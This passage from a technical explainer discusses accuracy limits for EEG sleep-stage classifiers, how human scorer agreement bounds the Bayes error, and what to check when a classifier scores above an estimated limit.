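The flow estimate for Fashion-MNIST, 3.36%, is close to Ishida and colleagues' 3.48% only by coincidence. The flow estimate is for ten classes and the original labels, whereas theirs is for two classes and the annotators' labels. For ten classes, the annotators' labels gave 28.25%.

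### Sleep stages

Metzner and colleagues applied their three classifiers to 68 full-night recordings of brain waves (EEG) during sleep, each from a different person. Specialists divide such a recording into 30-second epochs and assign each epoch to one of five stages: awake, REM sleep (in which the eyes move rapidly), or N1, N2 and N3, which run from light to deep sleep.

One epoch of a single EEG channel contains 7,680 voltages. Metzner and colleagues reduced these to six features, either the signal's strength at six frequencies from 5 to 30 Hz or its correlation with itself after six short delays. They trained and tested each classifier on one person's night at a time. The classifiers labeled each epoch without using the epochs before and after it.

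The perceptron and naive Bayes had similar accuracies, mostly between 30% and 60%. The Gaussian model with full covariance did much worse, with accuracy below 20% for some people. In their introduction, Metzner and colleagues take the similar results of the perceptron and naive Bayes as a sign that both had reached the limit for sleep staging. But in their discussion, they write that better networks might achieve more and that these accuracies therefore "do not represent the accuracy limit".

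The discussion is right, because the two classifiers used the same six features and could at best have reached the limit for those features, which may be far below the limit for the whole recording. They also learned from the same small samples, typically fewer than 1,000 epochs per person, so both probably had considerable excess error. Their accuracies were also low. N2 made up 48% of the epochs in a later collection of recordings, and if Metzner and colleagues' recordings were similar, always answering "N2" would have been about as accurate as their classifiers.

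They also state that classifiers can never exceed 70% accuracy on this kind of data because the stages overlap so strongly. Later systems have exceeded 70% with a single channel. *The Potential of Ensemble-Based Automated Sleep Staging on Single-Channel EEG Signal* compares four automatic systems and a combination of them on recordings from a wearable device. Their accuracies ranged from 84.3% to 88.8%, measured against the consensus of two human scorers. The three deep networks were more accurate than YASA, which relies on hand-designed features.

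Sleep laboratories normally use polysomnography, which also records eye movements, muscle activity and other signals. *Automated sleep stage and event detection algorithms using quality-controlled polysomnography annotations* reports an accuracy of 90.7% on such recordings, measured against consensus labels for 27 nights. Four human scorers reached between 90.2% and 91.6% on the same nights. In *Multicenter evaluation of the Waveband system for automated sleep assessment*, an automatic system agreed with the consensus of three experts on 85.6% of 36,474 epochs. It found only 57.9% of the N1 epochs, compared with 98.2% of the N3 epochs.

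These results are not directly comparable with those of Metzner and colleagues. The people and the equipment were different, and a consensus label is easier to predict than one specialist's label because it leaves out many individual mistakes. But the results differ too much to support a general limit of 70%.

Human scorers also disagree. Metzner and colleagues cite a figure of 70% to 80% for the share of epochs on which specialists agree, even with several EEG channels and other signals. In *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, ten scorers each matched the group's majority vote on 69% to 91% of epochs, and an automatic system matched it on 83%.

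The rate at which two scorers agree can be used to calculate a range for the accuracy limit, but it is not the limit itself. Suppose two scorers label each epoch independently and with the same probabilities. The second scorer's label is then like the label of a nearest neighbour with exactly the same features, so the rate of disagreement equals R_NN and Cover and Hart's bounds apply. For five classes, a disagreement of 25% puts the Bayes error between 13.7% and 25%. The best possible system would therefore match a single scorer on between 75% and 86.3% of epochs. If scorers agree on between 70% and 80% of epochs, the limit is between 70% and 89%.

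A system can therefore agree with each scorer more often than the scorers agree with each other, because it can always choose the most likely stage, while a scorer sometimes chooses another. *Fully-automated sleep staging for Parkinson's disease and isolated REM sleep behavior disorder* reports such results for 31 difficult recordings, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.54 between two human scorers, 0.59 between the system and the first scorer, and 0.58 between the system and the second. These values are unusually low because the researchers chose 21 of the recordings for the poor agreement between the system and the first scorer.

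So matching human scorers does not show that a system has reached the limit either, since each scorer is just another classifier.

### What to check when a score is above the limit

Suppose that the estimated accuracy limit is 84% and a classifier scores 87% on 400 test cases. There are four likely explanations:

1. **Chance.** At a true accuracy of 84%, the standard error for 400 cases is 1.8 percentage points. Even the Bayes classifier would score 87% or more about 6% of the time. With 4,000 cases, the standard error would be 0.6 points and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

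2. **Leaked test cases.** The classifier may have seen some test cases during training. If it has memorised 3% of them and is right on 84% of the rest, its score rises only to 84.5%. A score of 87% would require it to have memorised about 19%. That can happen: Ishida and colleagues cite a study of popular question-answering datasets in which 30% of test questions had a near-duplicate in the training data. Removing duplicates or collecting new test cases shows how much of the score depends on them.

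3. **Different labels, features or cases.** The estimate may refer to a different problem, as it did for CIFAR-10. Scoring the classifier against the labels behind the estimate tests for this. It is also worth checking whether the classifier had extra information, such as the neighbouring epochs in a sleep recording, and whether the test set has the same mix of cases.

4. **A bad estimate.** Only an estimate of the Bayes error that is too high can produce this result, so a small number of annotators is not the cause. Likelier causes are annotators who were less certain than they should have been, calibrated soft labels that discard information, or a generative model that makes the classes overlap too much. If the classifier still scores well above 84% on enough new cases with the same labels and features, the true limit must be higher than 84%.
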